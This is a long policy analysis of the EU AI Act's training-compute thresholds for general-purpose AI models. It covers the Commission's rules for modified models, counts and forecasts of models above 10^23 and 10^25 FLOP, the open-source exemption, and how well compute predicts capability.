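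The Commission does not discuss this case, which follows from reading the two texts together. There was little doubt that fine-tuning compute counts towards the 10^25 threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) had concluded before the guidelines appeared that it probably does. But no provider is responsible for the altered model, because the first developer is responsible only for its own later work on the model, and the second used less than a third of the original model's training compute, the threshold for becoming a provider.

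The gap is narrow because a modification that uses at most a third of the original model's compute can take the total past 10^25 FLOP only if the original used at least 7.5 × 10^24. If the original used 6 × 10^24, the modifier would need another 4 × 10^24 to reach the threshold. That is two thirds of the original compute, so the modifier would become the provider long before reaching it.

Still, the AI Office had identified this gap as a problem in April. It explained that nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk, so any such risk in the altered model would also go unassessed. The Commission gives no reason for abandoning the test.

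It could still argue that the company is a provider. The one-third criterion is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A change that takes a model past the threshold at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities could reasonably count as significant. The company would cite the European Commission's own FAQ, according to which modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's compute. The FAQ is no more binding than the guidelines, but it would be awkward to fine a company that had relied on it.

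The result would be reversed if the second company could not find out or estimate the original model's compute. Its threshold would then be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and it would become a provider because its modification used sixty times that. Oddly, a competitor that did the same work but knew the original's compute would not become one. The April test instead exempted modifiers that could not have known.

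The July text also leaves open how to treat modifications made in stages. Three companies might modify a model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute used to train the version it received. Together they would have more than doubled the original compute, yet none would have passed the one-third threshold if "original model" means the version each company started from. The Commission does not define the phrase or say whether one company must add up the compute from its own successive rounds of training, though it would be strange if a company could avoid the rule by pausing between rounds.

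The criterion also works poorly for distillation. A company that trains a small student model on the outputs of another company's much larger model may use only 2% of the compute used to train the larger one. If this counted as modifying the larger model, the company would have no duties, even if training the student took well over 10^23 FLOP. The more sensible reading is that the student is a new model and the company is its provider under the usual rules.

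### What a new provider has to do

If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. This rule comes from recital 109 of the Act, and the European Commission applies it in Section 3.2.1. A modifier above the compute threshold has to document what it changed, have a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. It does not have to account for the 15 trillion tokens used to train the original model. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs an authorised representative in the EU. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls the duties of model providers manageable, which seems fair when they are limited to the modification.

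If the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full set of duties. Under Section 3.2.2, the Commission presumes that the altered model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. In April, the AI Office also said that the modifier must assess the altered model's risks anew, using whatever information it has about the original. The July text omits that sentence, but it is hard to see how else a company could assess a model that behaves differently.

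Few companies will ever be in this position. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. A company with that much computing power could train its own systemic-risk model. Under the April version, a company that used between 3.3 × 10^21 and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model would at least have had to document the change. Under the July rule, it has no duties as a model provider unless the Commission finds the change significant on other grounds.

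A company that modifies a model and only uses it internally may still have a provider's duties. In Section 3.1.2, the European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to providing a product or service to others. A bank that heavily retrains a model and runs its customer service on it could therefore be a provider, even if it doesn't sell the model.

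A company can become a provider without doing any training. Under Section 3.1.3, if a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded the EU market, for example in the model's licence, and another company builds the model into a product that it sells there, the second company becomes the model's provider.

It can also be unclear who modified the model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, where the customer supplies examples and the developer keeps the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would suggest that the developer is the modifier. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has since published an FAQ that bases responsibility on the level of modification and operational control over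 the resulting system.

### A provider's own later versions

In April the AI Office proposed rules that would have applied similar thresholds to developers that altered their own models. The proposal counted a model as "distinct" if it came from a new large pre-training run, from a modification that used more than 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP (for the basic duties), or from one that significantly changed systemic risk, which the AI Office presumed above 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each distinct model would have needed its own documentation, training summary and, where relevant, risk assessment. Smaller modifications would have produced new versions of the same model. The developer would have had to update its paperwork for each version and, if the model carried systemic risk, might also have had to reassess the risks and add technical safeguards.

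In July the European Commission stopped applying these thresholds to a model's own provider. Everything the provider does to the model after the large pre-training run now counts as work on the same model. The Commission had already written in an earlier FAQ that different stages of development do not create different models. A provider can now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training and still have the same model, with one set of documents to keep current.

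But all the compute accumulates on that model. If the developer of the 9 × 10^24 model adds the 2 × 10^24 itself, its total is 1.1 × 10^25 and it must notify the Commission and meet Article 55. If an independent company does the same training on the same weights, nobody has those duties under the July criterion. A developer cannot exploit this by hiring a contractor, because work done on its behalf counts as its own. It could, however, sell the model to a partner that finishes the training on its own behalf, and the Commission would then have to show that the two were acting together.

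At the lower level, the provider is also worse off than an outside modifier. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* objected to this in response to the April paper. A provider would have to update its documentation after every small fine-tune, while an outsider below the threshold would have no paperwork, and the submission argued that this could discourage minor safety improvements. The Commission kept the difference in treatment. It is easier to defend than the one at 10^25, because the provider already has documentation to update and an outsider would have to create it.

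### Compute or capability

The same submission asked the Commission to drop the added-compute test. Its best example was a small company slightly altering a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. If the original training took 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tuning the model for safety with another 6 × 10^22, well under 1% of the original compute, would have pushed the total over the threshold and made the small company responsible for assessing systemic risk. The company might well have skipped the safety work to avoid that responsibility.

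That objection is sound, but the Commission could have met it without abolishing the test. Ignoring modifications that use less than, say, a tenth of the original model's training compute would have exempted the small company and still covered the 22% case. The submission also included a request for clearer treatment of proprietary platforms that host models, so protecting small modifiers was probably not its only purpose.

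The submission called for a capability test that modifiers could use as an alternative to compute. It built on the "safely derived model" in the third draft of the code of practice, a model made from one whose provider had already completed the code's systemic-risk process. Under that draft, a modifier could skip much of the safety work if the altered model did not outscore the original on any leading general benchmark, kept its safeguards and raised no foreseeable new risks. The submission proposed that matching or falling below the original in a majority of relevant categories should be enough.

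It listed six such categories. A capability test makes sense for modifications, perhaps more than for classifying whole models, because the original model provides a baseline. But a majority vote among benchmarks would miss the most important changes, such as a modification that improved a model only at autonomous tool use and software engineering, the two categories that matter most for cyberattacks.

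In Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*, partner Wouter Seinen said it was unclear how the Commission would audit a company's training compute, or what it would show about risk. The July criterion makes an audit harder because the Commission now needs reliable figures from two companies to calculate the fraction.

Seinen's second point has grown stronger as developers do more after pre-training. Erben and colleagues report that later training took 20% of the compute used for DeepSeek's R1, which is about a quarter of what the base model took. If another company had done that later training, the July criterion would not have made it a provider. Yet turning a base model into one that reasons step by step is surely a significant change in capabilities, so the indicator can miss the kind of change that the principle is about.

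Much smaller changes can cause more ordinary harms. Hacker and Holweg describe a company that adapts a chatbot to assess applicants for car insurance, using historical data that contains old biases. The change uses very little compute, but some applicants may face discrimination. They propose a hybrid test that combines a compute threshold with a structured assessment of whether the modification introduces or amplifies risks. The original developer would test the base model under general conditions, the modifier would test the altered model in its intended setting, and small companies would have simpler options.

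Their test would reveal more than the Commission's criterion does, but every modifier would have to do some risk analysis to find out whether it had duties. The Commission chose the one-third threshold partly to spare companies this analysis. That seems reasonable for fine-tuning on court judgments, but it is harder to defend for a modification of 10^24 FLOP, whose developer could easily afford a few weeks of testing.

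*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) sets out another option, which is to legally require the original developer to restrict how others change its model. For example, it might have to block fine-tuning that uses more than a certain amount of compute or would degrade the model's safeguards. The developer could do this only if it kept the model's weights on its own servers instead of publishing them.

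Some altered models may have no responsible provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of the uncertainty to the Act's failure to define an AI model clearly, and cites earlier work on the possibility that some modified models are unregulated. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds it is not always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply, and suggests they divide responsibility by contract.

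Such a contract could require a modifier to document even changes that use less than a third of the original model's training compute. It would also be useful if the modified model caused damage, because the guidelines do not apply to liability law. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. They want the same test to decide whether a company is a manufacturer and whether it has duties under Chapter V. Until a court or legislator agrees, a company that added 5% to a model's training compute could have no duties under Chapter V and still have to pay for damage its version causes.

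## Which developers and models the lines cover

Developers disclose their training compute only to the Commission, if at all, so outsiders have to estimate how many models are above 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP. These estimates usually come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute with a public database of more than 3,000 AI models. Epoch AI calculates a model's training compute from its size and training data, or from the chips used to train it, if the developer has published either. Otherwise, it estimates the compute from the model's performance.

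### Models above 10^23 FLOP

The Stack reported that when the Commission settled on 10^23 FLOP in July 2025, the database contained at least 201 models above that line and another 126 that might be. The total had been 11 in 2020 and 81 in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, a forecast from May 2025, puts the number of models "likely" to be above the line at 324 or more. That figure probably includes the unconfirmed models, since 201 and 126 add up to 327.

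The database has kept growing. In *CPSC 573 Final Project*, a University of Calgary student's profile of the data, Malik (2026) found 491 entries in the large-scale models file in March 2026. If unconfirmed models make up the same share of that file as of the July total, about 300 of the 491 are confirmed.

American companies developed over half of these models and Chinese companies a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025. The database credits 45 to the EU and 41 to the United Kingdom, but these counts may overstate Europe's contribution because one model can be credited to several countries. Malik found 35 entries credited to both the United States and France, counting models of every size.

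Far fewer models than this have duties that the Commission can enforce today, because some were never on the EU market, some generate neither language nor pictures, and those released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, is a better guide to the current number. The lab looked for the summaries of training content that every provider must publish. It found 39 and judged that another 20 models should have had one, leaving aside models with the later deadline. That suggests about 60 models, or somewhat more, since Google covers whole families of models with a single summary.

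The number of companies is even smaller. The AI Office sent its first requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. The Commission did not publish the full list.

### Models between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP

The Commission raised the threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, which excluded every model in between from the presumption it had proposed in April. The published summaries of the database include no direct count of these models, but Malik's figures allow a rough estimate.

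Of the models in the main file, 1,379 had a compute estimate. The median was 3.46 × 10^21 FLOP, so about 690 models were above that figure. These include about 300 confirmed models above 10^23 FLOP, which leaves about 390 between the median and 10^23. If those 390 are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of them, or 265, are between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP.

The main weakness in the estimate for the band is the number of confirmed models. If that number was still 201 in March 2026, the estimate rises to about 330, and if all 491 models were confirmed, it falls to about 140. The estimate also depends on an assumption of even spacing. Using the middle estimate, the April line would have covered nearly twice as many models in the database as the July line does.

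Not all of them would have created duties for their providers. About a fifth of the models in the database are in biology or computer vision, and most of those would have failed the output test at either line. If the same share holds in this band, the change exempted about 200 models that providers might otherwise have had to document. The true number could be much higher, because more than half the models in the database have no compute estimate and small models are the most likely to be missing from it altogether.

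### Models above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, as of mid-2025. It names another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. The 33 models come from twelve developers. American companies made 26 of them: eight from OpenAI, six from Google, five from Anthropic, two each from Meta, xAI and Inflection, and one from NVIDIA. Of the other seven, four are Chinese, two are from the French company Mistral, and one is from Aramco, the Saudi oil company.

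The list relies mostly on rough estimates of training compute. The institute rates nine of its estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the most models above the threshold, but none of their 19 models has a high-precision estimate, so outsiders know least about these companies' training compute.

When a language model's training compute is undisclosed, Epoch AI often infers it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows, and reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. To test the method, it hid the known figures and tried to recover them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

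In two of the test's seven estimates, errors of that size put a model above the legal threshold when it was actually below it. The method put Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, and one of Meta's Llama 3 models at 2.0 × 10^25 when the true figure was 6.3 × 10^24. It does not work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which get part of their performance from extra computation while answering. For those, the institute relies instead on what the developer could afford and what the model was probably built on.

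Thirteen of the 25 models with a numerical estimate are below 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI says its estimates could be off by a factor of three even in records it labels "confident", and by up to thirty in the speculative ones. So perhaps 20 models were clearly above the threshold in mid-2025, if we accept the argument that OpenAI and Google had the hardware to train their newest models at that scale.

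The legal count would differ from 33 even if every estimate were exact. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are listed separately, but OpenAI probably built them on earlier models, in which case the Commission would treat each as part of the model it came from. Inflection reported exactly 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, but the Act requires more than that. However, estimates based on parameters and training tokens leave out some of the computation that counts towards the cumulative total, so some of the 22 doubtful models may well be above the threshold once their developers include it.

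### Forecasts for 2028

Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval), with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the 90% interval is 45 to 148 and the median is 81. They project how much compute the world will use for training each year, then divide it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen in the past.

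Under this forecast, a fixed threshold covers more new models each year than the year before. Kumar and Manning expect a steady 14 to 16 models a year if the threshold instead moves with the frontier and covers only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far.

The forecast for 10^25 does not require developers to announce models much faster than they did in 2024. According to Epoch AI, they announced roughly two models a month above that threshold that year. At that pace, the total would rise from 33 in mid-2025 to 117 by the end of 2028, which is within the forecast interval. Reaching the median would take about three models a month, and reaching the top of the interval would take six or seven.

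No equally careful count has appeared since, but the limited evidence suggests a faster pace. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. If that was even partly right, the lower end of the forecast is out of date.

Epoch AI's own forecast, made a month after Kumar and Manning's, mainly concerns a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch first projects each year's largest training run from how much developers invest in hardware, how much computing a dollar buys, and how long a run lasts. It then projects how many notable models will appear and how many of them will be close to the largest in training compute, and distributes the rest according to the pattern since 2010. Notable models are those that set a record, attract many citations, have many users or matter historically.

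| Start of year | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median forecast passes 80 models at the start of 2028, about a year earlier than in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, but the two forecasts roughly agree given their wide ranges. The projected counts can change by up to a factor of two depending on which past year supplies the pattern of model sizes. They also leave out models made by further training an existing one. This fits the Commission's view of a provider's own later versions, but it would miss a company that heavily retrains someone else's model.

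Checking either forecast at 10^26 has become almost impossible. The mid-2025 list has two models above that level, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though the placement of Opus 4 is speculative. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimated that compute for frontier language models was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached around 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Growth may have stalled, but it seems much more likely that developers stopped publishing enough for outsiders to tell. If so, the public count is becoming less reliable as the number of models grows.

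### The developers by kind

The table gives examples from the different kinds of developer. The compute figures come from Epoch AI, except those for TinyLlama and Apertus, which are calculated from the published parameter and token counts. Every model in the table except TinyLlama was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

| Developer | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Quality of the estimate |
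|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | High precision |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Very probably | Speculative |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Very probably | Low precision |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No figure | Probably | Speculative |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | High precision |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Probably | Low precision |
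| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | Yes | High precision |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Narrowly | High precision |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | Published details |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | No | Published details |
| ETH Zurich and EPFL | Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | Published details |
| Academic team | TinyLlama | 2 × 10^22 | No | Published details |

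The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used about fifty times that much, and the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2026 were very probably well above the threshold too. But Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's smaller o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably all below it, so the same company can have models on both sides.

It can be hard to tell whether two such models are separate. AIAL found a training summary for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built Sol on Luna, one summary may be enough. AIAL nevertheless intends to treat them as separate models in future, and regards both as carrying systemic risk because of their size and abilities. The Commission would accept this judgement about capability only if the models' compute or a designation supported it.

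Mistral is the only EU company on the list of 33. Epoch AI estimated the compute for its first Mistral Large model, 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, from the cost of training and a French cloud company's prices. A modest error in either figure could put the model below the threshold. Mistral Large 2, with an estimate twice as high, is more likely to be above it. Judging by the list, only the basic duties apply to the EU's other developers, unless the Commission designates one of their models.

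Chinese developers have trained models both above and below 10^25 FLOP. In mid-2025, ByteDance's Doubao-pro, two of Zhipu's GLM-4 models and Huawei's Pangu Ultra were above it, while DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2.5 72B, which anyone can download, were below. Newer open-weight models are harder to classify. AIAL cites reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is comparable with the larger American models, but strong performance doesn't establish whether it exceeds the threshold, which is based on training compute.

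Academic and non-profit groups gained most clearly from the July change. TinyLlama, for example, was above the April line but is below the July one. Publicly funded models can still be far above it, however. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. This works out to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 60 times the lower line and almost two thirds of the higher one.

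### The open-source exemption

A university that releases its model as open source can be exempt from some of the basic duties that apply at 10^23 FLOP. Article 53(2) of the Act exempts providers of qualifying open-source models from preparing documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. Article 54(6) exempts such providers outside the EU from appointing an authorised representative.

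The provider still has two duties: to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training content. Keeping these duties makes some sense, because anyone who downloads a model can examine how it is built but can learn little from the weights about which texts the developer used. They may also be the hardest duties for a small developer working with text from the open internet.

The exemption could matter to many providers. Almost half of the models above 10^23 FLOP had downloadable weights in October 2024, and most of those were below 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*. To qualify, a provider must make the weights downloadable, publish information on the model's architecture and use, choose a suitable licence, and not make money from the model in certain ways.

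The licence has to let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Under Section 4 of the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, restricts use once a company has more than a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The provider may still require credit and require altered versions to carry the same or comparable terms. It may also restrict applications that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't discriminate.

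Under recital 103, the exemption does not cover components that a provider sells or "otherwise monetises". Monetising includes charging for technical support or for access through a platform, and using personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Deals between microenterprises do not count as monetising, and neither does just posting the model in an open repository.

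In Section 4, the European Commission ties the exemption to whether people can use the model without paying. This is milder than a literal reading of the recital, which could disqualify any company that gives away a model and sells help with using it, as many open-source businesses do to make money. A start-up that offers optional support contracts for a free model can keep the exemption. A start-up cannot keep it if it charges businesses for a model that universities use for free, or if it offers the model only on a platform where users must pay.

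The exemption leaves open developers with few duties above the lower line, but they take on more new duties than closed developers when they cross the higher one. Above 10^25 FLOP the exemption no longer applies, because Articles 53(2) and 54(6) do not cover models with systemic risk. A company with a closed model already has its documentation in place when it crosses that threshold, and adds notification and the duties in Article 55. An open developer has to add the documentation as well. If the Apertus team trained a successor with the same number of parameters on twice as much data, the successor would reach 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming that Apertus qualifies for the exemption now, the team would go from two duties to the full set, including appointing an authorised representative, since Switzerland is outside the EU.

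The same loss follows if the Commission designates an open model below the threshold as having systemic risk. A developer such as DeepSeek therefore has more to lose from designation than the developer of an equally capable closed model.

The exemption also does little for Chinese developers that ignore the remaining duties. AIAL found a published summary from only one of them, MiniMax. It found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi, Huawei or Moonshot, all of which had recently released models. Releasing the weights under a generous licence would excuse these companies from the documentation but not from the summary. A few may be able to argue that they have not placed a particular model on the EU market, but that argument looks weak for a model that anyone in Europe can download.

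### Meta's Llama licence

Meta offers its Llama 3.1 models for download and has long called them open source. Their licence restricts acceptable uses. It also requires a company with more than 700 million monthly users to seek a separate licence from Meta, according to *Compute-intensive models*, a version of Epoch's database.

The user limit is enough to disqualify the models, whether or not the restrictions on use would pass as proportionate safety terms. The Commission's test is whether the licence gives the required rights to everyone, and this one withholds them from anyone with more than a certain number of users. That is so even though the limit affects only a handful of the world's largest technology companies.

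The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and the 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10^24. Both are between the two thresholds, so whether Meta has to document them depends on the licence. With the user limit in the licence, Meta has all the basic duties, due by August 2027 because the models were already on the market. If Meta removed the limit and the other terms met the conditions for the open-source exemption, only the copyright policy and the training summary would still be required. The 405-billion-parameter model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the higher threshold, so changing its licence would not change Meta's duties.

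Meta can easily afford the documentation and may prefer to keep the licence limit, which stops its biggest rivals from using its models freely. The limit could be a greater burden for a smaller company. If a start-up retrained the 8-billion-parameter model with more than a third of the original training compute, it would become the provider of the altered version. It would struggle to claim the exemption by publishing that version under a freer licence, because it cannot grant users rights that Meta did not grant it.

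## Whether training compute still picks out the most capable models

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable. This threshold can misclassify models in two ways. A capable model may fall below it, so its developer never has to notify the Commission. Or a model may be above the threshold even though newer models have long since overtaken it, so its developer does safety work meant for frontier models. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that most of the very best models are probably still above the threshold, but so are many that are no longer among the most capable. It also suggests that developers just behind the frontier can increasingly stay below the threshold.

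### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) made the now-standard defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They argued for using compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, make much the same case in the later Joint Research Centre study. A developer can estimate compute before training, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can check the figure against the developer's chips without seeing the model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

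A developer can lie about its training compute, but to stay below the threshold honestly it has to train less, which normally produces a weaker model.

The link between compute and capability is strongest across large differences in scale. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs produced models that were better at predicting the next piece of text. They also note that training compute grew about a hundred-million-fold in a decade, while language models improved enormously. The link is much weaker across smaller differences. Compute only weakly predicts a model's average performance over many tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP is almost certainly more capable than one trained with 10^22 in the same year. But the Act also treats a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP differently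 from one trained with 8 × 10^24, even though a gap that small is very weak evidence of which model is better.

The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to risk. She called the link "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and expected fixed thresholds to do little to reduce risk. Her objection is weaker against the EU's rules than against a threshold used alone, because the Commission can designate a model at any level of compute. But the Act also relies more heavily on compute than Heim and Koessler proposed, so errors in the threshold matter more. They wanted a filter that leads to further scrutiny, whereas in the EU the full set of systemic-risk duties applies as soon as a model is over the threshold, unless its provider successfully contests the classification.

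### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training compute. The clearest evidence so far came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included some that advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less compute. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning.

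Training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A year later, Anthropic was training frontier models with less than a fifth of that. McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute, so the apparent stall in the largest known training runs may be partly real.

However, a reply to backslashN's post points out that, because of the word "most", the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. Training compute may therefore still identify the most capable models, even if it is a weaker guide to the models just below them.

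Better algorithms can cause the threshold to miss capable models and to include models that are no longer among the most capable. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. A model that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train today could be matched in two years with 10^25, which does not exceed the threshold. Meanwhile, models trained with older methods stay above it. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, almost four times the threshold, but it is no longer one of the most advanced models.

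Whether needless coverage or missed models will be the bigger problem depends on what developers do with the compute they save. Erben and colleagues observe that the industry has tended to use it for larger training runs, with compute for notable models growing four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024. If that continues, frontier models will stay far above 10^25 FLOP and needless coverage will be the bigger problem, as the forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* imply. If more developers do what Anthropic seems to have done with most of its 2026 models, the bigger problem will be missed models.

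### Distillation

Distillation mostly causes the compute threshold to miss capable models, because a distilled model's count leaves out the compute used to train the model it learned from. In Burden and colleagues' tests, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 outscored a much larger Llama model. A developer would have to train a model that small on about 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the largest dataset in the Commission's examples has 36 trillion.

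Erben and colleagues give an older example from a benchmark of school mathematics problems, on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to get 80% of the answers right. Fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%. This took about 2% as much compute as the model's original training. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%.

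They describe these results as similar to the larger model's, but 68% is well below 80%. They also caution that small models seem to lack the larger ones' flexibility across fields, so a distilled model may be excellent at what it learned from the larger model but mediocre at other tasks.

The legal definition may also exclude student models, because high-impact capabilities must match those of the most advanced models and students are usually less capable than their parents. A student nearly as good as last year's best model may therefore fall outside the definition as well as below the compute threshold, even if last year's model was dangerous enough to need supervision.

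### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

A comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 shows how much later training can add, because the three models have almost identical pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later training. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports these figures from a post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also have near-identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

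Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found the same thing across companies. He predicted the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their release dates and how well their base models predicted text. Among models with equally good base models, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace did not depend on better pre-training.

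Reinforcement learning also takes compute, which the EU's cumulative count includes, but developers have been getting large gains from a fairly small share of the total. This weakens the link between training compute and capability. DeepSeek's R1 is the best example of a capable model that the threshold misses. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Later training added about a quarter as much again, bringing the total to roughly 4 × 10^24. That is less than half the compute that triggers the presumption, yet DeepSeek reported reasoning scores close to those of OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models in the world.

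GPT-4.5 shows the opposite error. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and it had a lower loss than o3, but it scored 137, twelve points below o3. A developer that uses most of its compute for pre-training can end up far above the threshold with a model that others soon overtake.

If developers come to use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, cumulative training compute will rise and some of the models the threshold now misses will exceed it. That depends on the Commission counting the compute used to generate sampled attempts during reinforcement learning, and it has not yet said clearly whether it will.

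### Extra computation at the time of use

A user can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by asking it many times and choosing the best answer. None of this is training, so no version of the count includes it. A model with 40 billion active parameters uses about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to write a thousand answers of 10,000 tokens each, which is less than a ten-millionth of the systemic-risk threshold.

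Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that using more computation to run a model threatens the whole approach of setting training-compute thresholds, because a model below a threshold could become as powerful as those above it. He doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, since performance levels off until researchers find better ways to use it. But he also reproduces results from the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, in which performance kept improving as inference compute increased 10,000-fold.

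It is hard to say how much of recent progress came from this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that capabilities began to improve faster just when developers, within a few months, increased computation at the time of use, relied more on reinforcement learning and introduced visible reasoning steps. One of its four measures, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, showed no acceleration. This would fit the idea that some of the gains need ample resources at the time of use. Epoch AI suggests instead that developers' reinforcement learning had not focused on such tasks.

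Extra computation of this kind makes the threshold miss capable models, but does not make it cover models needlessly. It is also the hardest problem to fix by changing how compute is counted because, as Ord points out, a threshold that included it would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. The developer of a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP cannot know before training how much computation its customers will use on each question. The Commission can test the model with plenty of computation and designate it on that basis, but only after someone has built it.

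### The Joint Research Centre's studies

On 14 October 2025, the Joint Research Centre published six studies on classifying models, according to the European Commission. A pool of 15 outside experts produced them between September 2024 and June 2025, and the conclusions are the experts' own. They cover training compute, generality, safety benchmarks, reach, modified models and ways to identify high-impact capabilities.

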